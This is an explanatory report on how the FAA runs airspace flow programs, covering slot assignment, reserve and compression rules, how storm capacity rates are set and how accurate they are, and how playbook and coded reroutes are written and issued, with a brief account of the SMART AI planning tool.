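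The Unified Delay Program (UDP) combines the two. It sets aside reserve slots for pop-ups, but adds the average delay before looking for one. The pop-up due at 19:07 would get the first reserve slot from about 19:15 onward, up to the maximum delay. The FAA preferred this method in 2011, partly because software can reassign unneeded reserve slots.

Managers then decide how many slots to reserve. The FAA suggested 3% for a low level of pop-ups, 5% for a medium one and 10% for a high one. These percentages apply to the throughput rate, a measure of the area's peak flow without the program, rather than to the lower program rate. If the throughput rate is 100 flights an hour and the program admits 70, a 10% reserve takes up ten of the 70 slots.

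Too small a reserve leaves pop-up flights with long delays, while too large a reserve makes the listed flights wait even though slots go unused. The FAA advised managers to vary the reserve over the program, with fewer slots at the start, when they know more of the demand, and near the end, when pop-ups are rarer. They should also reserve fewer slots if they expect many flights to route out of the area, and more if they expect traffic to move in from other constrained airspace.

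### Refilling slots and revising the program

Cancelled and late flights can leave slots unused while other flights wait on the ground. In March 2007 the FAA introduced *adaptive compression*, which looks for such slots and offers them to the next available flights. Staff previously had to do this by hand, according to AviationPros' *FAA Air Traffic Program Saves $27 Million in Delays during First Year* (2008).

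Suppose D's airline cancels it and has no other flight for the 19:15 slot. Compression can move E up to 19:15 and F to 19:20, which leaves 19:25 open. Another flight has a better chance of using this later slot. An airline that still has plans for a cancelled flight's slot can set a "slot hold" flag to control how compression treats it. The airline can also report the earliest time a flight could arrive, which helps the software avoid assigning it a slot it can't make.

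Compression works only if the next flight can leave earlier than planned. By then the airline may have told the crew, ground staff and passengers to expect a longer wait. The FAA observed in its 2011 guide that moving flights earlier is harder than adding delay.

The sources differ on what happens to a slot when its flight routes out of an airspace flow program. The 2008 announcement described compression as refilling slots after a flight is "cancelled, delayed or re-routed." But in the 2011 guide, the FAA told airlines that TFMS discards the slot when a flight routes out, which leaves no slot for compression to fill. If D routes out under this rule, E and F keep their delays of 12 and 13 minutes until managers compress or revise the program, even though no flight will cross at 19:15.

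The two accounts may concern different cases, since the 2008 description of compression is mainly about airport arrival slots. A flight that takes a longer route to its destination stays in the airport's program and frees its first slot by arriving later, whereas a flight that routes out of an airspace flow program leaves that program. The 2011 guide is newer and more specific, so it is better evidence on this point, but it is uncertain whether TFMS still discards these slots in 2026. An airline that swaps its flights before rerouting keeps its better slot under either rule.

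When the weather or demand changes more substantially, managers can revise the program's hours, rate, exemptions or scope, and the software then recomputes the slots and sends out new EDCTs. Managers can't add or remove the same number of minutes for every flight. If the storms clear or demand falls well below capacity, the Command Center cancels the program.

When the Command Center cancels a program, a flight within 45 minutes of its filed departure time gets a new EDCT, which is the latest of three times: 15 minutes after the cancellation, ten minutes after the filed departure time, or the earliest departure that the airline's data allow. For example, if the cancellation comes at 18:00, a flight that filed for 18:10 and can be ready by 18:12 gets 18:20. The same rule applies to a flight that routes out of all programs this close to departure.

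### When another restriction applies

A flight to Newark may be subject to both a ground delay program at its destination and an airspace flow program on its route. The ground delay program takes precedence and sets the flight's departure time. The flight stays on the airspace flow program's list as known demand but does not get a second EDCT.

A likely reason for giving the destination airport's program priority is that a flight can go around a block of airspace but can't avoid its destination. If the airspace flow program had priority, the flight might reach Newark when the airport had no room for it and have to circle. Because the airport's program has priority, the flight instead crosses the constrained area at a time that doesn't match one of the airspace flow program's slots, which is usually easier to handle.

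These mismatches add up when many flights are bound for airports with programs of their own. Suppose C, with its 19:10 slot, is going to Newark, and a ground delay program issued there later changes its takeoff time so that it reaches the boundary at 19:20. No flight then crosses at 19:10, and C arrives at the same time as E. If the Newark program had come first, Flight Schedule Monitor could have counted C at 19:20 and assigned the other flights slots around it. The FAA therefore recommends issuing ground delay programs first when managers are confident they will need them.

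A ground stop overrides every other initiative, so a flight it covers cannot leave even at its EDCT. When the stop ends, the flight's original slot may have passed, and it gets a new EDCT if the airspace flow program is still running. After a long stop, many such flights can be free to leave at once, and managers may have to revise the whole program to spread them out again.

Reroutes change which flights are on the list to which an airspace flow program assigns departure times. The right order for issuing the reroute and the program depends on whether the reroute takes flights out of the constrained area or into it.

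If a reroute will take flights out of an airspace flow program, the Command Center should issue the program before the reroute. Airlines then have slots for those flights and can swap those slots before the flights leave the program.

If the reroute sends flights into the area, managers should issue it before the program. Otherwise, the rerouted flights count as pop-ups and may use up the reserve or push traffic above the rate. Managers first set up the FCA and issue the reroute, then wait 15 minutes for TFMS to process the flights. After checking the new demand, they model the program and issue it.

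The FAA also advises managers to define these reroutes by whether a flight crosses an FCA, rather than by when it departs or arrives. An airspace flow program changes departure times, so a reroute defined by time could start or stop applying to a flight without any decision by its airline.

### The software in 2026

TFMS still appears to be the system behind airspace flow programs in late 2026. It builds the flight lists and calculates entry times, and Flight Schedule Monitor uses its data to model programs and assign slots. The FAA is replacing it with Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). In the FAA's announcement of a challenge for vendors, Administrator Bryan Bedford called the existing technology "decades-old" and said it had performance and maintenance problems.

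In September 2025, the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* set out a five-year timeline for replacing TFMS. It described the scope of FMDS as equivalent to the existing TFMS requirements, which suggests that the functions behind airspace flow programs will carry over. FMDS users will see traffic, weather and traffic management initiatives in one application.

The FAA chose Air Space Intelligence as the contractor in June 2026. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization*. The company expects to deploy the system fully within 24 months, by about mid-2028. In an updated account of the FMDS project, the FAA still calls TFMS the nationwide system for planning and carrying out traffic flow measures.

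One part of the new software, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), is already in use. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes it as an addition to FMDS that looks for conflicts between schedules, weather and capacity before aircraft depart. The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November announced its extension to all 22 en route centers, including those outside the contiguous states.

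SMART uses artificial intelligence and about 200 streams of data, including controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to individual facilities. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that local managers decide whether to follow the recommendations and that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that the FAA describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside its existing systems. SMART is therefore unlikely to have taken over assigning slots and EDCTs.

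The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by the time of the November announcement, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, too few to show how SMART would perform when a line of storms affects hundreds of flights. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training.

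## How the hourly rate through a storm is set, and how accurate it is

Before the software can assign slots, the Command Center has to decide how many flights an hour the program will admit. It usually has to set this rate before the storms have formed, and it discusses the number with the airlines whose flights the program will delay.

### Agreeing on a number

An earlier edition of the FAA's traffic management order lists the steps for setting the rates. The Command Center identifies the constraint and models the program's possible rates, scope and duration. It sends out a proposed advisory unless it has to act at once, then holds a conference with the affected facilities and the airlines to discuss the expected traffic and the proposed rates. Once the program is running, the centers monitor how well it works and tell the Command Center what to adjust, a duty the FAA gave them in a 2007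 notice. Each hour can have its own rate, and managers often revisit the rates on their two-hourly planning calls.

For the ready-made programs, managers had guidelines based on past traffic. Robinson and colleagues reproduced the guidelines for the two programs the Command Center used most. FCAA05 covers flights through the Cleveland center toward the Northeast, and FCAA08 covers the flow farther south, through the Washington center. The 2008 figures are in flights per hour.

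| Expected impact of storms | FCAA05 | FCAA08 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–85 | 135–145 |
| Medium | 65–75 | 125–135 |
| High | 55–65 | 115–125 |

In its 2011 guide, the FAA expressed the same kind of guideline as a percentage cut from the throughput rate, the area's peak flow without a program. The cut was 10–15% for low impact, 20–25% for medium and 30–35% for high. To find the throughput rate of a newly drawn area, a manager averaged the four highest half-hour traffic counts and doubled the result. For example, counts of 42, 44, 46 and 48 flights average 45, so the throughput rate is 90 an hour.

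A throughput rate of about 90 also happens to reproduce the FCAA05 guidelines, since the three cuts then give roughly 77–81, 68–72 and 59–63 flights an hour. The FCAA08 guidelines cut less than the percentages would. Moving from low to high impact lowers each program's rate by 20 flights an hour, which is a quarter of FCAA05's traffic but only a seventh of FCAA08's. This may be because the southern program has to leave room for flights avoiding the northern one.

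The percentages were never binding. The FAA told managers in 2011 that "there is no set level" and that they should ask the affected facilities how much traffic they expected to take.

By 2023 the starting point had changed a little. In the FAA's *2023 AFP Guidebook* (2023), managers begin with an "unconstrained throughput" for each established area. Analysts take the 14 busiest days from a period of months or years and average the three busiest hours of each. For the Northeast they used 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic reduced traffic. The result for JX5, an area in the Jacksonville center's airspace, is 221 flights an hour. The FAA stresses that these figures are reference points, not program rates.

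Managers start from the reference point and weigh a list of factors to set the rate. These include the space between the storms, the storms' type and speed, and whether any main routes will stay open throughout. Managers also allow for staffing, turbulence, and how many flights are climbing or descending rather than cruising. To favor departures from the region, they should set a lower rate for arrivals. The factors have no assigned weights, so two experienced managers could reach different rates from the same list.

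Analysts need about four hours to calculate a reference point for a new area, and if a manager changes the floor or ceiling of an established area, its existing reference point is no longer valid. Managers therefore have to use a quicker estimate for areas drawn on the day.

The FAA asks managers to save the lowest rate for the worst hours, lowering the rate in steps beforehand and raising it in steps afterward. When the problem is heavy traffic without storms, the rate should stay close to the unconstrained rate. In either case, managers should base the rate on the constraint and not choose it "to generate delay."

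### Twenty program days in 2007

Robinson and colleagues studied how well managers judged these rates for FCAA05. They examined all 20 days that the Command Center ran the program in 2007, from 9 May to 9 October.

On average, the Command Center issued the program at 10:50 a.m. Eastern time and started it at 12:50 p.m. Storms began to develop in the airspace 20 minutes later and peaked at 4:50 p.m. The program ended at 7:30 p.m., more than three hours before its planned end. Airlines were supposed to get at least three hours' notice, but got it on only 10 of the 20 days.

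Managers were already lowering the rates before the program began. Between the program's issue and its start, the average rate fell from 86 flights to 81 for the first hour and from 81 to 77 for the second. The weather can't explain this, because the storms had generally not yet formed.

When the programs started, the average rate planned for the third hour was 81. On 15 of the 20 days no other hour had a lower planned rate, so managers seem to have expected the worst weather around then. When the worst weather came, the average rate was 74. This average covers 19 days, because on 9 May the storms peaked before the program started. The researchers concluded that planners had overestimated capacity by about 10%, and thought the true error was probably larger, since other restrictions were also reducing traffic by then. But managers had also chosen the rate of 74, so the 10% is the difference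 between two planning decisions, not between a planned rate and the measured capacity of the airspace.

Managers did adjust the rate to the type of storm. At the worst point of the day, the average rate was 69 for storms in a line, 73 for clusters and 82 for scattered cells. They also set early rates roughly 5–15% lower when the storms were organized or when forecasters had high confidence in them. But the response looks weak for the most severe days. Even with a line of storms, the average stayed above the guidelines' 55–65 for high impact. One center traffic manager said the effect on traffic doubles when storms cross from the Cleveland center into the New York center. Yet the average rate was only 10% lower when the worst storms were in New York's airspace (71) than when they were in the eastern part of Cleveland's (79).

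The worst storms were in the New York center's airspace on 13 of 19 days. The Command Center had a different ready-made program, FCAA01, for storms approaching the New York airports, and the researchers suggested it might have suited many of those days better.

On eight days, managers changed the rate after the program had started, and on six of those they lowered it. On all six, organized storms had moved into the New York center and lowering the rate wasn't enough, so the FAA also added ground stops or ground delay programs at New York airports.

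On 15 of the 20 days with airspace flow programs, the FAA also used ground stops or ground delay programs at New York or Philadelphia airports to deal with storms on the routes leading there. Airspace flow programs were meant to replace this practice. The researchers counted only cases with no storms near the airport and no trouble from wind, low cloud or poor visibility. On the other five days, the storms were mostly small, scattered or far to the west. Three of the programs on those days lasted less than three hours, and the researchers wondered whether the FAA had needed them.

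Airport programs take precedence over FCAA05, and the researchers suspected that these programs had taken over so many of its flights that managers saw little point in keeping it going. That would help explain the early endings. The researchers could not explain why managers preferred airport programs to cutting FCAA05's rate more sharply. Most of the airport programs applied to flights from the majority of U.S. airports, including some with clear routes.

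Surplus arrivals also interfered with departures, a problem the FAA and the airlines tried to solve in New York in 2013. Lincoln Laboratory observers testing a separate planning tool in 2007 found that controllers had closed New York and Philadelphia departure airspace at times on half of the storm days they watched, which the researchers estimated at about 30 days a year. Those storm days were not the same set as the 20 program days, so we can't use the figure to determine how often FCAA05 in particular caused the problem.

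### Why the rates started high

Robinson and colleagues asked a national traffic management officer why the Command Center didn't impose lower rates from the start, especially on days when everyone expected severe storms. The officer described "substantial pushback" from airlines over almost every program. To get their agreement, the Command Center almost always began with higher rates and cut them later, when many of the extra flights were already in the air.

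According to the officer, the airlines didn't trust the forecasts or the way planners interpreted them. They doubted that a program would save as much delay as the FAA promised, or that it would suit their business. They may also have believed that ground stops, reroutes and wider spacing would work just as well if the storms did arrive. Waiting also spared them the program's delays if the storms never came.

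That is an FAA official's view of the airlines' motives, but the study's results partly support the airlines. On four of the six days when managers had to lower the rate, a high-confidence forecast issued four to six hours ahead had put the storms in the right place, but had predicted only sparse coverage. Very different weather can follow a forecast of sparse coverage, and the researchers admitted that they didn't see how anyone could confidently set a rate from one.

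An unnecessary program is expensive for airlines. They may cancel flights, delay connecting passengers or burn extra fuel on longer routes, and they can't undo those choices when the sky clears. Traffic managers suspected that airlines were especially unwilling to cancel flights in the summer of 2007 because their aircraft were so full. Full aircraft made the airlines' caution more understandable, but fewer cancellations also left more flights in the queue than planners had expected from earlier years.

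Later FAA figures also suggest that programs are often planned to run longer than needed. The Command Center ran 601 airspace flow programs between January 2018 and July 2022, and cancelled 416 of them, or 69%, more than an hour before their planned end. It cancelled another 132 within the last hour, let 25 run to completion and extended 28. Cancelling early can be good management, and a cautious end time is easy to shorten. But a plan that the FAA usually ends early does not give airlines a very firm basis for cancelling flights.

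The weakness in the airlines' position is that an airline can benefit from waiting while others bear the risk. If it resists a low rate and the forecast is wrong, its own flights stay on time, but if the forecast is right, controllers and every other airline using the same routes have to deal with the surplus aircraft.

Attitudes seem to have shifted since then, at least at some airlines. United Airlines urged "Don't wait, make the call" in its 2025 proposals for severe weather. The FAA's 2023 guidebook still allows a joint decision to "wait and see," but treats it as one of the circumstances in which the usual five to six hours of preparation won't be possible.

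### What a wrong rate costs

Managers have to rely on forecasts because they must decide to hold flights hours before storms affect them. Venuti and Klingle-Wilson (2016) calculated how many hours in *2015 Operational Observation of CoSPA and Traffic Flow Impact*. Most U.S. flights last one to two hours, and planning before departure takes another one and a half to two, so a decision to hold those flights on the ground has to come two and a half to four hours before the storms affect them. Storms typically reduce capacity for two to four hours, so a manager who wants to choose both the start and the end of a program needs a forecast reaching four and a half to eight hours ahead. Deep cuts need especially early decisions, because halving the arrivals at a major airport means holding some flights that last more than four hours.

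Suppose the storms leave room for 60 flights an hour over two hours, but the program admits 80. Over the two hours, 40 more flights head for the area than it can handle. Managers can delay those still at the gate, but those in the air have to hold, divert, take a longer route or squeeze through, all of which add to controllers' work. If the storms instead leave room for 80 an hour and the program admits only 60, it leaves 40 crossings unused, and raising the rate afterward can't recover them. Both errors amount to 40 flights, but a rate that is too high burdens controllers and airborne crews, while one that is too low mainly burdens airlines and passengers on the ground.

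Short notice makes an excessive rate more likely. By default, the software exempts flights that are within 45 minutes of departure when the Command Center issues a program. This is convenient for passengers already boarding, but a program issued at the last minute misses many of the flights about to enter the area. Managers can shorten the exemption to 30 or 20 minutes or, as a last resort, assign delay to every flight that hasn't taken off.

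The FAA now also suggests a lower rate in the first hour if too many aircraft are already on the way, whereas in 2007 the first hour usually had the highest rate.

Errors in the rate at the end of a program also affect delay. In one FAA example for JX5, the forecast showed the storms weakening at 23:00 UTC. The software calculated that raising the rate to the unconstrained 221 flights an hour at that point, instead of keeping the reduced rate for longer, would save 2,546 minutes (more than 42 hours) of delay.

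### From radar data to a flow rate

Robinson and colleagues thought that realistic rates would be easier to negotiate if everyone on the call saw the same capacity estimate. They adapted a model that uses the weather along each route to estimate how many flights can get through.

The model starts with radar measurements of how much water a storm holds and how high it reaches. For each small patch of the map, it uses these measurements to calculate the probability that a pilot at a given altitude would turn away.

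It then treats each route as a strip 40 kilometers wide and divides it into segments 55 kilometers long, about four minutes of flying. Within the strip, it looks for the path with the least threatening weather. If several are equally good, it picks the one whose narrowest point is widest. The weather on either side of that narrowest point determines the route's *blockage*, a number from 0 for a clear route to 1 for a closed one.

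Blockage is a weighted average of the probability that pilots will avoid each patch of weather, with nearer patches counting for more. The average includes only patches at least as bad as the worst one the path has to cross. If even the best path crosses a patch that 70% of pilots would avoid, the blockage is at least 0.7.

The flow on a route is then:

flow = (1 − blockage) × fair-weather traffic

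The researchers took fair-weather traffic from the average of three storm-free days. Adding up the routes gives the flow across the whole boundary. Suppose three routes normally carry 8, 6 and 4 flights in a certain period:

| Route | Fair-weather flights | Blockage | Estimated flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.25 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | | 9 |

Half the usual traffic can get through. A program rate based on this estimate would admit 9 flights in the period.

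Storms away from the boundary can also reduce the flow across it. The model checks each route ten minutes' flying before the boundary, at the boundary, and ten and twenty minutes beyond it. It evaluates each point at the time the aircraft would be there and uses the highest blockage of the four. Route B could be clear at the boundary and still have a blockage of 0.5 because of a storm farther on.

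The formula assumes that a route never carries more than its fair-weather share, so it can underestimate the flow when controllers move flights from a closed route to an open one. In the table, the total excludes C's four flights, although controllers might move some of them to A.

The researchers tested the model on three days of widespread storms: 1 June 2006, 27 July 2006 and 27 June 2007. They compared its traffic estimates for a moving 15-minute period throughout each day with the number of flights that actually crossed the FCAA05 and FCAA08 boundaries. The median error for individual routes was zero, and well over half of the estimates were within two aircraft of the true count.

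An error of two aircraft is small for a whole boundary but large for a route that carries four in 15 minutes. More importantly, the test used weather observed by radar instead of a forecast, so it only checked whether the model could turn known weather into a traffic count. A manager's full task is harder because it also depends on predicting the weather.

The estimate was most clearly wrong on 27 June 2007 at FCAA08, where actual traffic exceeded it from about 1 p.m. until midnight. The researchers believed that storms had pushed flights south from FCAA05, so the southern routes carried more aircraft than on a fair day. A second version of the model, based on each route's maximum fair-weather traffic, fitted better.

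The same day is the best example of a fixed rate erring in both directions. Robinson and colleagues analyzed FCAA05 by destination and found several periods after the program's 1:30 p.m. start when more aircraft crossed than even the maximum version of the model allowed. From about 7 p.m., fewer flights crossed toward New York and Washington than the model allowed. If the estimates are right, the program admitted too many flights in the afternoon and too few in the evening. But the afternoon flights did get across, so either controllers were working beyond a comfortable load or the model had underestimated the available space.

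The researchers hoped that estimates by destination would let managers set a separate rate for part of a boundary, or stop traffic to one airport instead of three.

### Forecasting capacity hours ahead

Matthews, Veillette and colleagues (2017), in later work at Lincoln Laboratory titled *Translating Convective Weather Forecasts into Strategic Traffic Management Decision Aids*, measured a region's *permeability*, meaning how much of it aircraft can still fly through. They drew imaginary routes side by side across the region and scored each one: 1 if it was passable, 0.8 if aircraft needed only acceptable detours, 0.5 if the outcome was uncertain and 0 if it was impassable. The permeability is the average score. A region with four passable routes, two needing acceptable detours, two uncertain and two impassable would have a permeability of 66%.

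The researchers compared this measure of permeability with traffic between the Cleveland and New York centers on 139 days from 2011 to 2015. Traffic fell as permeability fell, but flow rates sometimes differed considerably in similar weather. The highest rates usually came just after storms had begun to affect the airspace, and lasted no more than a few five-minute periods. The researchers called these rates "achievable" and the rates that controllers maintained for long periods "sustainable".

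Matthews and colleagues suggested that planners might choose a rate near the achievable maximum for a short storm and one nearer the median for a long storm. A rate near the maximum relies on controllers working unusually hard for a while, and the traffic counts don't record their workload. They acknowledged that future tests should separate days when managers reduced the flow from days when controllers absorbed a heavier workload.

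Low traffic can also be a misleading sign of low capacity, as it was in the New York center in July 2006. On 13 June 2014, permeability began to recover at 3:30 p.m., but ground stops at the New York airports kept traffic falling until after 5 p.m., when it was down to 11 aircraft an hour.

The researchers combined four kinds of weather forecast to predict permeability up to 12 hours ahead. They trained the system on the summers of 2013 and 2014 and tested it on the summer of 2015, using about 6,000 forecasts for each hour of lead time after removing periods when storms had no effect. Projecting the current movement of storms worked best at short range but quickly lost skill beyond three hours. The combined forecast matched the observed permeability better than any single one. The improvement was greatest three to four hours ahead, which is about when airlines should be getting notice of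 a program.

The researchers measured this skill by the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, which is unaffected by a constant error in the forecast. A system that always predicted 20 percentage points too much capacity could score very well, but a manager who followed it would overload the airspace every time.

The system also gives a range for each forecast, which the researchers expected to contain at least 60% of outcomes. On 14 July 2015, the forecasts made one, four and eight hours ahead all predicted the main loss of capacity in New York airspace at about 5 p.m. The eight-hour forecast predicted an earlier drop, around noon, later than it happened. The four- and eight-hour forecasts also predicted that the airspace would return to normal sooner than it did, so a manager relying on them would have raised the rate while storms were still blocking routes.

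Matthews and colleagues didn't try to forecast the capacity of individual sectors because they thought forecasts made several hours ahead couldn't be precise enough. A program rate can therefore limit the traffic through a broad stretch of airspace, but it can't ensure that the flights are spread safely among the sectors inside it.

Lincoln Laboratory put the forecasts into a tool called Traffic Flow Impact and watched FAA and airline staff use it on eight storm days in 2015 and 2016. Observers recorded 124 uses, including 89 to get a general picture of the situation and 19 to choose the settings of an airspace flow program. The 47 people who answered surveys generally found the tool helpful for understanding the weather's effects, although their answers varied.

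A shared estimate may especially help newer staff. Venuti and Klingle-Wilson found that more than 60% of traffic managers had been in their current position for five years or less, and they blamed inexperience for breakdowns in coordination between facilities. In 2015, users asked for the tool to suggest actual flow rates instead of just showing how badly storms would affect an area. R&D World has since described it as offering a set of possible rates based on the forecast.

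The choice of rate could become more automatic. In *Recommending Strategic Air Traffic Management Initiatives in Convective Weather*, Jones, Ellenbogen and Glina (2021) proposed four methods for recommending a program's settings when the forecast is uncertain, two of which explore possible decisions partly at random. In 2025, United asked the FAA to extend the use of a throughput model from the Northeast to the rest of the country.

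## How playbook reroutes are written and put into force

The FAA's National Playbook is a catalogue of reroutes that en route centers have checked and agreed to in advance. These reroutes give flights another way to their destinations, whereas an airspace flow program only holds them back from a line of storms. Each entry, or *play*, covers a situation that comes up every storm season, such as a blocked airway or a closed arrival route. Under *Section 22. National Playbook* of the FAA's traffic management order, managers can also use plays for military operations, communications problems and other disruptions.

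### One play, line by line

The FAA's *National Severe Weather Playbook* (2025), the edition for 12 June to 6 August 2025, contains a short play named ATL NO JJEDI. It applies when flights to Atlanta can't use JJEDI, one of the airport's published arrival routes. Other plays use JJEDI for traffic from Florida and the East Coast.

The heading gives the affected flow (Atlanta arrivals over JJEDI) and six centers: Atlanta, Washington, Jacksonville, Miami, Fort Worth and Memphis. A note adds that the Jacksonville and Miami centers have several options, depending on the situation. The rest of the play is a list of routes, shown here with the origins spelled out.

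| Flights from | Route to Atlanta | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville center, except six airports | AMORY Q110 DAWWN BEORN HOBTT2 | |
| Columbia, Charleston, Jacksonville, Myrtle Beach, Savannah, St. Simons Island | QUIWE LEAVI OZZZI1 | |
| Miami center | AMORY Q110 DAWWN BEORN HOBTT2 | |
| Jacksonville center | PATOY JAWJA CABLO ENNTT HOBTT2 | West option |
| Miami center | PATOY Q116 JAWJA CABLO ENNTT HOBTT2 | West option |
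| Jacksonville center | PATOY JAWJA CABLO CEW FRDDO HOBTT2 | Alternate west option |
| Miami center | PATOY Q116 JAWJA CABLO CEW FRDDO HOBTT2 | Alternate west option |
| Six airports in Maryland and Virginia | FLASK OZZZI1 | |
| Seven airports in North Carolina and southeastern Virginia | RDU SHPRD LEAVI OZZZI1 | South option |
| Fort Worth center | MEM HUTCC KNSAW RUSSA GLAVN1 | |

On the third line, a flight from Miami goes to the point AMORY, follows the airway Q110 to DAWWN, continues to BEORN and joins the HOBTT2 arrival, where the 2 is the version number. If that route isn't suitable, managers can choose the west option, or the alternate west option when the points HRBBY and JEBRO are unavailable.

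The six airports on the second line have their own route. They lie east or southeast of Atlanta, and reaching HOBTT would presumably take their flights too far out of the way.

The last line probably moves the Texas flights to a different arrival, GLAVN, to make room for the Florida traffic that this play sends over HOBTT. Flights from Texas have no reason to use JJEDI, but in other plays they arrive over HOBTT. A storm southeast of Atlanta can therefore change the route of a flight from Dallas.

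The playbook saves managers a lot of coordination on a larger play such as ATL NO CHPPR GLAVN, which covers the loss of two Atlanta arrival routes. The play lists 19 centers and includes a route for flights from a twentieth, Boston. Without it, managers would have to find a path from each origin during the storm, check that its segments connect, and get the centers along it to agree. The play leaves them mainly to ask whether each center can take the traffic that day. They must still ask because the order forbids them to use a play until the Command Center has coordinated it with the affected traffic management units.

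A few routes need further coordination before they can be used. For example, one alternative in ATL NO HOBTT, for flights from the Houston center, requires prior coordination with the Fort Worth center every time.

### Getting a play into the book

A center that wants to add, change or delete a play sends the Command Center the play's name and a description of the change. The Command Center evaluates the request and coordinates it with the other centers involved. It also reviews the whole playbook once a year. The order's formatting rules help prevent gaps in a route. For example, each airway needs a published entry and exit point, and a route can't begin or end with an airway.

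The FAA updates the playbook every 56 days, when new aeronautical charts come out. Many of the changes are clerical. The June 2025 edition modified 198 plays, more than two dozen of them because one arrival procedure had changed from AALLE3 to AALLE4. A play with an outdated procedure could give a pilot a route that is no longer on the charts.

Centers must submit changes at least 60 days before publication, which is longer than an edition stays in effect. For the update of 7 August 2025, the deadline was 8 June, four days before the previous edition took effect. A center that found a flaw in a play on 12 June, the day that previous edition took effect, would have missed the deadline and had to wait for the October edition, after most of the thunderstorm season.

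The playbook itself gives a much later deadline for changes to the same update, 31 July. The 2008 and 2016 editions also put the deadline one week before the next update, so it isn't a misprint. According to NBAA, the FAA releases a preview of each edition seven days before it takes effect, and the printed deadline may be for final corrections to changes that the centers have already agreed on.

The FAA's *National Severe Weather Playbook* more than doubled in 17 years, from 162 plays in the 2008 edition to 279 in the 2016 edition and 378 in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition's printed total is 379, which includes a play deleted in that edition.

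### Coded and improvised routes

A play reroutes traffic from many airports at once. A *coded departure route* (CDR) is an alternative route between two airports, and its eight-character code stands for the full path. The FAA's *Coded Departure Routes (CDRs) Format* (2026) gives the example ORDLAX01, from Chicago O'Hare (ORD) to Los Angeles (LAX). This route runs over the points MZV and LMN, then along the airway J64 to CIVET and the arrival into Los Angeles.

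The code can save radio time because a controller can clear the pilot for "ORDLAX01" instead of reading out the whole route. The FAA's *Section 19. Coded Departure Routes* allows these short clearances only where the FAA and its customers have signed an agreement on procedures, or for private operators who write "CDR Capable" in the flight plan. Pilots need the current codes on board and should ask for the full route if in doubt, according to *Coded Departure Routes (CDR)*, a guide from the flight-planning service FltPlan.

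Centers write the coded routes, and every affected facility must approve them. The routes follow the same 56-day cycle as the playbook, but the database stays open to changes until 36 days before publication. The FAA then checks it for errors. If a center can't correct an error immediately, the route drops out of the database for that cycle.

When no prepared route fits, the Command Center's en route team works out ad hoc routes for closures caused by storms, rocket launches or military activity, and for shortages of staff or equipment (Meyer and Shuler, 2025, *SWAP 2025 Briefing*). Some of these routes are fairly predictable. For example, when a launch closes airspace off Florida's east coast, airlines can expect the team to send traffic from South Florida to the state's west coast.

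Plays in regular use have already been tested in traffic, but new routes may need adjustment once aircraft start flying them. For the 2025 security restrictions around Bedminster, New Jersey, the Command Center prepared new reroutes but told airlines to expect changes as controllers learned where the flows conflicted.

### Recommended and required routes

The Command Center can recommend or require any of these routes, and the FAA's *Section 20. Route Advisories* requires every route advisory to state which applies. Airlines and FAA facilities should consider a *recommended* route and must act to comply with a *required* one. An advisory can also announce a planned measure that managers may or may not carry out, or only provide information.

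Federal regulations let any operator refuse a particular route, even a "required" one. The operator can then accept a ground delay, divert to another airport or ask to stay on its filed route. In practice, NBAA tells its members, a flight included in the advisory must fly the required route to get through the constrained area.

The Command Center can assign a route to all departures between certain places during certain hours, or it can draw a flow constrained area and reroute only the flights that would cross it. Meyer and Shuler say the Command Center uses the second method whenever possible, because it leaves out flights that would miss the problem anyway. An airline can also avoid the area by leaving slightly earlier or later, changing speed or filing a route around it. Under the Bedminster reroutes, a flight from Philadelphia to Europe that stayed south of the area didn't have to follow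 the published route.

Airlines can also use early intent to move flights around a constrained area before the FAA requires them to. The FAA's *Enhanced Traffic Management Tools* (2007), a bulletin for air traffic staff, announced that this process would begin that spring under the name integrated collaborative rerouting. Under the current order, the Command Center discusses with airlines and centers what it wants from flights due to cross the area, and may suggest routes. Airlines then have a set period, the *early-intent window*, to respond.

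An early-intent message changes a flight's expected route in the FAA's software, so managers can see the effect on sector traffic before the airline files a plan. They can then decide whether the remaining flights need required routes, an airspace flow program or nothing. The FAA (2012) once wanted the window to open at least 45 minutes before the process took effect, but the current order sets no minimum.

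The window also gives an airline a reason to wait. If its competitors move enough flights, the problem may disappear and its own flights can keep the shorter route. If the competitors wait too, the FAA may choose a default route for the airline's flights, which could be worse than one the airline would have picked.

### From the Command Center to the cockpit

The Command Center can start a play on its own initiative or at a center's request. The play becomes active once the Command Center has coordinated with the affected facilities. The Command Center then issues a numbered advisory that describes the routes, the traffic they apply to and the hours, and tells the affected centers by voice.

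*Reroute Prediction Service* (Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an advisory from the evening of 7 December 2011 (8 December in UTC). It required new routes for departures from Washington's three main airports to upstate New York, New England, eastern Canada and Europe. The advisory covered departures between 00:20 and 03:00 UTC and listed the probability of an extension as "low." A reroute can also include altitude and spacing restrictions. In this case, most flights bound for the Boston center's area had to enter the Cleveland center at or below 22,000 feet, 20 miles apart.

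How a flight gets its new route depends on how soon it leaves. If departure is at least 45 minutes away, the airline should amend the flight plan itself, so it can also recalculate the fuel. If departure is less than 45 minutes away, the center responsible for the departure airport makes sure the flight is on the correct route. If the aircraft is already in the air, the center controlling it when the advisory arrives is responsible for the reroute. A controller then has to give the pilot the new route by radio, which takes close to a minute per aircraft during a storm.

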